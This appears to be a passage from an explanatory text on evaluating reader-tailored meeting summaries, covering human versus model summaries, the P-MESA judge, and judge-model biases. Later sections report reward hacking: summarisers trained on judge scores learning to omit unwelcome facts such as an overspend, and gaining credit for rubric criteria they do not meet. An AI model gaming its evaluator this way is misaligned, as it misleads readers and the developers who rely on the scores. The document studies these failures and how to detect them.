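A new board member may not know what a login bug is. Explaining the term adds information that isn't in the transcript, so a strict check against the source would flag it as invented. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives the best evidence of how much this matters. Its title is a reply to *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023), which reported that summaries by language models such as GPT-4 were more fluent and more factual than human ones.

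Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. The five collections contained Chinese web novels, scientific papers with summaries for lay readers, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded conference talks, and EU laws in 24 languages, but no meetings. Only 167 of 787 workers passed the test required to take part. For each of 1,820 sources, three of these workers judged the human summary and the five models' summaries, shown in random order and without names.

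The workers preferred the human summaries overall and rated them higher for informativeness and faithfulness. The models might have seen the published human summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues had 81 people write 120 new ones, with up to two hours for each. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five collections.

They also used four programs that break a summary into small claims and check each one. When the programs could use both the source and the web, human summaries scored higher than the models', by 0.04 to 0.13 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. With the web switched off, the result changed for one collection:

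| Share of claims that the source supports | Human summaries | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Science for lay readers | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| News | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Conference talks | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| EU laws | 0.85 | 0.79 |

People who write about science for the public often add accurate background that isn't in the paper, which lowered their scores under the stricter check. With web access restored, the human score for lay science recovered to about the level of the other collections. This suggests that most of the additions were true, though the programs couldn't measure whether readers found them useful.

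What counts as an invention depends on the instructions. For four of the collections, Liu and colleagues told the models not to introduce anything absent from the source. For lay science, they asked for a short definition of any technical term that the summary couldn't avoid. A definition that isn't in the source would therefore be allowed in a summary of a biology paper but not in a summary of a law. The people who wrote the original human summaries had never seen these instructions, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but those who wrote the 120 new summaries had.

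These findings seem to conflict with *References Matter*, where three students rated models' summaries about as highly as human ones, or higher. The models it tested were older and two were very small, so progress in models can't explain the difference. The conflict is fairly mild on faithfulness, where the human summaries averaged 4.48 out of 5, the same as Claude 3.5, below GPT-4o (4.61) and above Qwen 2.5 (4.33) and Llama 3 (4.14). With only 48 documents, the gap between GPT-4o and the human writers could be due to chance.

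Length may explain more. The human summaries in *References Matter* averaged about 52 tokens, or one or two sentences, which leaves little room for mistakes. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the models could write up to 1,024 tokens, often about very long sources. When judge models scored the lay-science summaries, humans led in faithfulness by 0.26 points on the shortest third of papers and by 0.57 on the longest third. The two studies also defined faithfulness differently. The students checked whether the source supported each statement, while the workers could look up general knowledge elsewhere, so only the students could mark a human writer down for explaining a term.

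Both definitions are useful for the project meeting. The board member wants true explanations, wherever they come from, while the auditor wants to know what the team knew and said. Suppose the company's bug tracker shows that the login bug has locked out 200 customers, but nobody mentioned this at the meeting. If the minutes include the figure without noting its source, the auditor may conclude that the team knew this and still gave Priya until Friday. If someone misread the accounts and the true overspend was £45,000, the auditor needs the £40,000 figure given at the meeting and the finance director needs the correct one. A writer can serve all of these readers by marking additions and corrections as notes.

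### When a reader would rather not know

Suppose the finance director approved the spending that caused the overrun, and would be happier with a summary that left the overrun out. Several evaluation methods would reward the omission, because the director would prefer that summary in a comparison, leave the overrun out of a rubric, and delete it from a recap. Developers who trained a system on those choices would teach it to hide overruns from the person who has to deal with them. A task-based test would expose the problem, because the director's forecast would be wrong.

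*JANUS* is about institutions that want to play facts down, but its rule for choosing facts also suits this case. A fact had to be able to affect the recipient's decision, and the unfavourable facts were ones that "a reasonable recipient would want to consider". That standard depends on the reader's situation, not on what the reader would enjoy hearing, and it requires the summary to include the overspend.

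A summary should sometimes leave out what its reader doesn't want to know. A patient may ask for a summary of a hospital visit without survival statistics, and that choice mainly affects the patient, who can ask for the figures later. But if the finance director doesn't hear about the overspend, other people lose money. A summary can also mention a subject and leave the details for later, as in "The minutes report an overspend that needs your decision". "The team discussed the budget" would be too mild, because the director could reasonably ignore it.

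This limit on tailoring lets somebody else decide what readers need. A cautious employer could keep adding compulsory facts until Priya received the full minutes. A company worried about lawsuits may also not want the auditor to learn about Tom. A short list of compulsory facts for each job would reduce both problems. It could cover only what the reader is responsible for acting on and any risks of serious harm to other people. The company should write the list before the meeting, when nobody knows whom it will embarrass.

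### Which requirements can be the same for everyone

The claim that faithfulness binds every summary holds for false statements. It doesn't cover everything that can leave a reader with a false belief.

| Requirement | Same for every reader? | What depends on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The summary contains nothing false | Yes | How severe the penalty is |
| Additions are true, and readers can tell them from what the source contains | Yes | Which explanations are useful |
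| Wording and omissions don't lead the reader to a harmful wrong conclusion | As a rule, yes | Whether a given text passes |
| The reader gets the facts they are responsible for acting on, welcome or not | As a rule, yes | Which facts those are |
| The summary has the right breadth, detail and length | No | The whole standard |

An evaluator can check a summary for false statements once, against the transcript and without a reader profile, and use the result for Priya, the finance director and the auditor. Only the penalty for each false statement needs adjusting for the reader. If several people will get the same summary, the largest penalty is the safest, because any of them might act on the mistake.

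The evaluator needs to check for misleading wording separately for each reader. They can ask what Priya, the finance director or the auditor would wrongly believe after reading the summary, and whether that reader would act on it. "Slightly over budget" would pass for Priya and fail for the finance director, even if both judges agreed every word was true.

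## Can a language model judge on the reader's behalf?

Few companies would pay people to check every meeting summary three times, once each for Priya, the finance director and the auditor. A judge model could do it in seconds. The proposal is to give the model a reader profile along with the transcript and the summary, and have it score the summary as that reader would. It should mark Y down for leaving out Priya's bug when given her profile, and mark X down for leaving out the £40,000 when given the finance director's.

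Kirstein and colleagues built P-MESA to do this for meetings, by adding a reader profile to every prompt of a judge much like MESA.

### How P-MESA works

Kirstein and colleagues took P-MESA's criteria from research on personalised text. They started with 50 papers published between 2018 and 2024, kept 36, and found nine candidate dimensions in them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 48 meeting summaries, each for a different reader profile, and three annotators tried out the nine dimensions on them. Kirstein and colleagues then dropped "personal preferences", which covered style and format, because the meeting collections contained too little information about them. They also merged two dimensions about the reader's aims, which left seven.

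Scoring follows MESA's three stages. GPT-4o lists possible faults, rates how serious each is for the reader, and gives each dimension a mark from 0 to 5. A higher mark means a worse summary, the opposite of most scoring systems. Under the finance director's profile, X might get 0 for factuality and 5 for completeness.

To test P-MESA, six annotators marked a second set of 48 summaries, all from different meetings. The table compares their marks with P-MESA's. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faults that P-MESA detected and the share of fault-free cases that it passed. The last column shows how well P-MESA's marks tracked the annotators' ratings of severity.

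| Dimension | Question about the summary | Balanced accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Does the transcript support every claim? | 91.7% | 0.76 |
| Completeness | Does it include everything critical to this reader? | Not reported | Not reported |
| Relevance | Does everything in it bear on the reader's role? | 93.3% | 0.78 |
| Goal alignment | Does it serve the reader's main aims? | 92.7% | 0.81 |
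| Priority structuring | Do the most urgent points come first? | 90.2% | 0.73 |
| Knowledge-level fit | Does the detail suit the reader's expertise? | 90.0% | 0.70 |
| Contextual framing | Does it give the background the reader needs? | 89.1% | 0.79 |

The mean correlation was 0.76. Overall, P-MESA missed 7.8% of the faults and raised a false alarm in 10.9% of the fault-free cases.

The published results omit completeness and instead include personal preferences (89.4% and 0.75), the dimension that Kirstein and colleagues had dropped. Those figures may belong to completeness, but that is a guess. The omission is unfortunate because X fails the finance director on completeness. The number of ratings is also unclear. According to the main text, all six annotators rated every summary. According to an appendix, four people rated each summary, but each annotator rated only about eight summaries,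 which would be enough for just one rating per summary.

### Judging for someone else

A more serious objection is that none of the six annotators was a reader described in the profiles. All were research assistants or doctoral candidates in their twenties, with backgrounds in computer science, psychology and communication science. Like GPT-4o, they had to infer what someone with a given role and goals would need. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o applies the definitions to a profile much as trained annotators do, but not that the judgments of either match what the reader wants.

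A judge model that agrees closely with an annotator may agree much less with the reader the annotator stands in for. Suppose the judge and the annotator give the same pass-or-fail verdict on 90% of summaries, and the annotator and the reader agree on 70%. The judge could then agree with the reader on anywhere from 60% to 80% of summaries, depending on how often it disagrees with the annotator when the annotator disagrees with the reader. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the judge and the reader agree on 66%.

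The judge and the annotator may also make the same mistake. If Priya's profile describes an engineer who needs to know her tasks and deadlines, both would probably accept "Priya fixes login bug by Friday". But Priya knows that the team has several login bugs, so she would ask which one.

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) compares models' judgments with people's own answers. Models given a short description of a person judged about as accurately as crowd workers who did the same task, but the models' accuracy was low, probably because the descriptions left out too much. The study suggests that when people's own answers can't be collected, such judges are most useful if evaluators keep only the high-confidence verdicts.

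### Following stated requirements

Judging on a reader's behalf is easier when somebody has already written down what the reader requires. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) tested this early on in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, using a collection they named InstruSum. They took BBC articles of about 1,000 to 1,200 words and wrote 100 requirements for summaries of them, such as a timeline of what an article said about Ford. For each requirement, crowd workers ranked four summaries from OpenAI models and a fifth that a model had written and a person had edited.

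Liu and colleagues then tried 40 ways of using a language model as the judge, combining 11 models with four methods of scoring, ranking or comparing. The one they considered strongest, GPT-4 comparing two summaries at a time, had an agreement of 0.277 with the crowd workers on overall quality, compared with 0.443 among the workers themselves. GPT-4 was much better at ranking the systems by average quality, but there were only five systems.

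GPT-4's preference for longer summaries explains part of the shortfall. Its overall judgments agreed slightly more with a rule that always picks the longer summary (0.304) than with the workers' judgments. The workers' agreement with that rule was only 0.112. GPT-4 was also worse at detecting irrelevant material than missing material. Both weaknesses would make it a less reliable judge for Priya, who wants a three-sentence summary.

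Judge models have improved greatly since then. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a phone according to a user's preferences. It turns those preferences into criteria, and a judge model checks whether the agent met each one. In a sample of 100 tasks, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. A second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, agreed with the first on 95.9%. It is probably easier to check whether an agent carried out a request on a phone than whether a summary gives enough background. But some of the criteria in Priya's rubric are much like the phone criteria, such as whether the summary gives the new launch date.

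### Predicting what a person wants

Results are less impressive when the judge has to work out the person's wishes from a profile. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge model chose the more personalised of two responses and agreed with the majority of human annotators 90.14% of the time. The annotators were nine computer science graduate students reading the same profiles, so this result has the same weakness as P-MESA's.

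*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used real listeners. A model condensed each person's listening history into a profile, and a judge model used the profile to predict whether episodes would suit them. The judge identified 66% of the episodes that clashed strongly with a listener's interests.

The most demanding test comes from Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. Their system, MyScholarQA, writes reports on scientific literature for a particular researcher. It infers a profile from papers the researcher has chosen, proposes ways to tailor the report, and carries out the ones the researcher approves. The system did well in a conventional evaluation with simulated users. For instance, judge models that had seen a simulated user's profile preferred the tailored proposals to generic ones more than 91%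 of the time. But in an early trial, five real users liked roughly 60% of the tailored proposals and roughly 60% of the generic ones.

Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each while they used the system on their own questions. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of its output. Their complaints included nine common faults that the earlier evaluation had missed. Some profiles exaggerated the user's expertise, some proposals were too narrow, and some reports were too vague to be useful.

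Balepur and colleagues tested whether a judge model could have predicted these complaints. They gave four models the same material the researchers had seen, along with a definition of each fault and six examples. For every output that a researcher disliked, the test included two that the same person liked, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right about two-thirds of the time. None of the four models did significantly better than that.

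The test was deliberately hard, because one of the two liked outputs was the one most similar in style to the disliked output. Stronger models or more training data might help, although changing the number of examples made little difference. The researchers' ratings are also only predictions of how useful a report will be. This is still the best evidence here on whether a model can replace the reader, because the ratings came from the people the reports were for.

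These studies involve different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a model is much more reliable at checking a requirement Priya has stated than at guessing one she hasn't. Model-written rubrics often miss what people care about, so it is safer to get a few criteria from Priya and let the model apply them.

### One generator grading another

There is also a more general argument against letting a model judge without reference summaries. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, point out that a system that writes summaries can be described as a function that scores each possible summary $y$ of a source $x$, together with a search for the one that scores highest. A reference-free metric $M$ also scores $y$ given $x$, so the same kind of search turns it into a writer:

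$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y} M(x,y)$$

Adding a reader profile $r$ changes the score to $M(x,r,y)$ but not the argument, provided the writer also has the profile. Evaluating a summary with such a metric amounts to having one generator grade another. Deutsch and colleagues draw three conclusions from this:

- A developer can search for the text that the metric likes best and get a very high score without writing a good text.
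- The metric favours systems that resemble the model inside it.
- It may give a better text, including one by a person, a lower score.

A metric can score a wrong translation above a correct one. Deutsch and colleagues searched for the translation that scored highest on a metric called Prism-src. The German word *Kater* can mean a tomcat or a hangover, and the search translated a man's bad hangover as "one powerful cat". This scored −0.4, while the correct human translation scored −1.6.

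A simple program built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever article sentence most raised the score on QuestEval, a question-based metric. Its summaries got the highest QuestEval scores in two collections, but in one of them they were among the worst on ROUGE-2. Nearly all the systems in both collections also scored higher on QuestEval than the human references did.

The summary results are weaker evidence than the cat example. Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of the optimised summaries, so they scored them with metrics that compare a summary with a reference. The references came from the news collection whose references the SummEval experts had rated poorly, so QuestEval's higher scores for some of the systems may have been correct.

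The mathematical equivalence alone doesn't disqualify a model as a judge either, since a person who reads the transcript and marks a summary is also giving a score based on $x$ and $y$. The test for either judge is whether the summary with the highest score would also be good for the reader. COMET-QE, a translation metric trained on people's ratings, was less biased against human translations than Prism-src, so the problem depends partly on how a judge is trained.

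Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose faults, not to measure progress. P-MESA can help with diagnosis, because a developer who sees a 5 for completeness knows what to look for. But Kirstein and colleagues also used it to compare systems, with GPT-4o as both writer and judge. They tested a method called SCOPE, in which the model answers nine questions about the reader before choosing facts. SCOPE's summaries got better P-MESA scores on most dimensions than summaries from simpler prompts. Five human annotators, who were also judging on the readers' behalf, ranked SCOPE first across 20 meetings, so GPT-4o's bias toward its own writing probably doesn't explain the whole result.

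### Do current judges prefer machine writing?

Small judge models often prefer machine summaries to human ones. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine models, most or all of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer, choose between human and machine summaries of the same articles. They kept both kinds to about 100 words, showed every pair in both orders, and counted a choice only if it stayed the same. In over 94,000 judgements, the models rarely chose the human summary. For all but one of the nine, the preference for machine text was stronger when the two summaries shared fewer words. The preference appeared even when a model with only a billion parameters wrote the machine summary.

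Fang and colleagues call this a bias, but they had no human ratings to show which summaries were better, and about half of their articles came from the news collection with the poor references. The prompt also asked for the "best summary" without giving criteria.

Language model judges do not always prefer machine writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues used stronger judges with clearer instructions. The judges were the same five models that wrote the machine summaries, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They preferred the human summaries to each model's in 70% to 95% of comparisons, slightly more often than the crowd workers did.

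Liu and colleagues got this result after excluding every model's judgments of its own summaries. When they included those judgments, the ranking of human and model summaries reversed for some models and qualities. A company that uses the same model to write and judge summaries can't exclude such judgments.

### Does the judge respond to what the text says?

A language model judge can agree fairly well with people and still be sensitive to things that shouldn't affect its scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the description of each quality level but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a 2 wherever it previously gave a 4.

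Judges also change their marks when nothing has changed, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal scale twice. They then calculated

$$\Delta=A_{\text{repeat}}-A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of marks that stayed the same on the second run and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that matched after reversing the scale and converting the marks back. On the SummEval news summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated 90.1% of its marks but matched only 65.2% after the reversal, a difference of 0.249. GPT-5.4 was less consistent from run to run (86.2%) but much less affected by the reversal (81.9%), so its difference was only about 0.04. Across seven judges and five collections, 30 of the 35 differences exceeded the threshold of 0.02.

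This matters for P-MESA, where 5 is the worst mark. A judge that associates high numbers with quality could give a summary 4 because it is good. P-MESA's agreement with the annotators suggests that GPT-4o usually avoided this mistake, but a company that switches to another judge should test the new one for it. Kim and colleagues propose scoring in both directions, converting the reversed marks and averaging the two, which requires one extra run.

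Evidence from inside judge models is more reassuring. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied Themis and Prometheus, two small models trained for judging. They had GPT-4o insert specific errors into news summaries, such as a swapped name or a wrong tense. They then copied parts of a model's internal activity on the clean summary into its run on the faulty one, and measured how much of the clean summary's rating this restored.

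In both models, the early layers registered the error near the changed word. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, carried the signal to the end of the text, and later layers turned it into a rating. Both models penalized swapped names and reversed meanings most heavily, and Themis penalized wrong tenses least. Their ratings therefore reflected particular errors and not just a general impression of the writing.

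Vasava and Jiang kept only the cases in which the error changed the rating, so we can't tell from their results how often these judges overlook an error. All eight types of error also changed words in the summary rather than leaving out a fact. An omission has no location in the summary and matters only to some readers, so we can't assume that a judge detects the missing £40,000 in the same way as a wrong name.

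### Would a panel do better?

In *Beyond Consensus*, two judges who discussed each summary matched human ratings less closely than a single judge did, though discussion might be expected to correct a single judge's biases. The paper tested six small and medium-sized models. A strict judge and a lenient judge, both played by the same model, scored news summaries, read each other's reasons and revised their scores over several rounds. Their final average had a correlation of 0.409 with human ratings, compared with 0.458 for a single judge.

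The strict role was mainly responsible for the drop in correlation. Human ratings averaged 4.29 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for the single judge and 3.83 for the pair. When both judges had the same neutral instructions, the correlation recovered to 0.447. Discussion itself did little harm, but it worked no better than using a single judge.

The experiment used strict and lenient roles, not different readers, but a forceful role could still dominate if simulated versions of Priya, the finance director and the auditor negotiated one score. It is safer to keep their scores separate.

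### When the score becomes the target

A judge's scores are more likely to mislead when developers use them to train the system that writes the summaries. In reinforcement learning, the system produces many summaries, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Deutsch and colleagues had to search for texts that exploited a metric, but training does this search automatically.

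Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with those it gave before training. The judges chose the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. A more accurate judge can't fix this discrepancy if the rubric leaves out something important, such as precision or brevity.

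Judges on *RubricBench* agreed with people much more often when they had a human-written rubric, so a verdict reached without one isn't automatically right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds stronger evidence because it also checks criteria not used in training. Training a model on rubrics for medical consultations raised its coverage of the required content by five points but lowered its appropriateness by 28, to less than half the original level. Judges from two model families also preferred the untrained model when they had no rubric. A judge from the same family as the judge used in training detected less of the decline.

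The total score can rise while parts of it fall. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that training favours the aspects of quality that have the most criteria and sacrifices others. If the finance director's rubric had six criteria about including facts and one about length, training could produce a system that ignores length. Xia and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing answers on each aspect separately before combining the results.

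Developers can detect some of this during training. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores answers to unfamiliar test questions twice, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge marks nine of ten equally weighted criteria as met and the stronger judge accepts only six of those nine, the gap is 0.3. A growing gap suggests that the system is learning to get credit for criteria it doesn't meet. But both judges use the same rubric, so comparing them can't reveal a missing criterion. That requires a check outside the rubric, preferably by the people who will read the summaries.

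### Checking the judge against real readers

A company should test a judge model on its own readers before relying on it. Engineers, finance managers and auditors could first correct their profiles, then rate a sample of summaries written for them without seeing the judge's marks. To reveal omissions, the company should then show them a list of what happened at the meeting and let them change their ratings. Some should rate the same summaries again a few weeks later, because a judge can't be expected to match readers' ratings more closely than readers match their own earlier ones.

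The company should then compare the judge's error rates across groups of readers. Suppose it has pass-or-fail verdicts from 60 engineers, 30 finance managers and 10 auditors, and the judge matches 57, 27 and 5 of them. Overall agreement is 89%, but agreement with the auditors is only 50%, no better than a coin toss. With just ten verdicts, the true rate for auditors could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, so the company should collect verdicts from more of them. It should also count the bad summaries the judge passes separately from the good ones it fails, because if readers pass 90% of summaries, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 90% of the time without catching a single bad one.

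Swapping the profiles tests whether the judge uses them at all. As with the reversed scales, the change has to be larger than the difference between two identical runs. These invented marks follow P-MESA's scale, where 0 is best:

| Mark | Priya's profile | Priya's profile again | Finance director's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, completeness | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Y, completeness | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| X, factuality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
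| Y, factuality | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This judge passes because its completeness marks move in the right direction, and by much more than they did in the repeat run, while its factuality marks stay the same, as they should. If Y still got 4 under the finance director's profile, the judge would not be taking the reader into account.

A judge could pass this test by relying on stereotypes, for instance by rewarding any mention of money when the reader works in finance. Smaller changes to the reader's profile can expose this. Adding that the finance director has already approved extra funds for the overspend should make the £40,000 less urgent, while changing the director's name should make no difference. Even a judge that passes may respond correctly to the profile but misjudge what the actual reader needs, so swapping profiles can't replace the readers' ratings.

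The company should repeat all of this whenever it changes the judge model, the prompt or the kind of meeting. A larger model isn't necessarily safer. In Kim and colleagues' tests, reversed scales affected the larger of two Qwen models more than the smaller one on four of the five collections. Keeping the readers' ratings reduces the work of each new test. But developers shouldn't use those ratings to train or adjust the judge, and some ratings should come from new readers each time.
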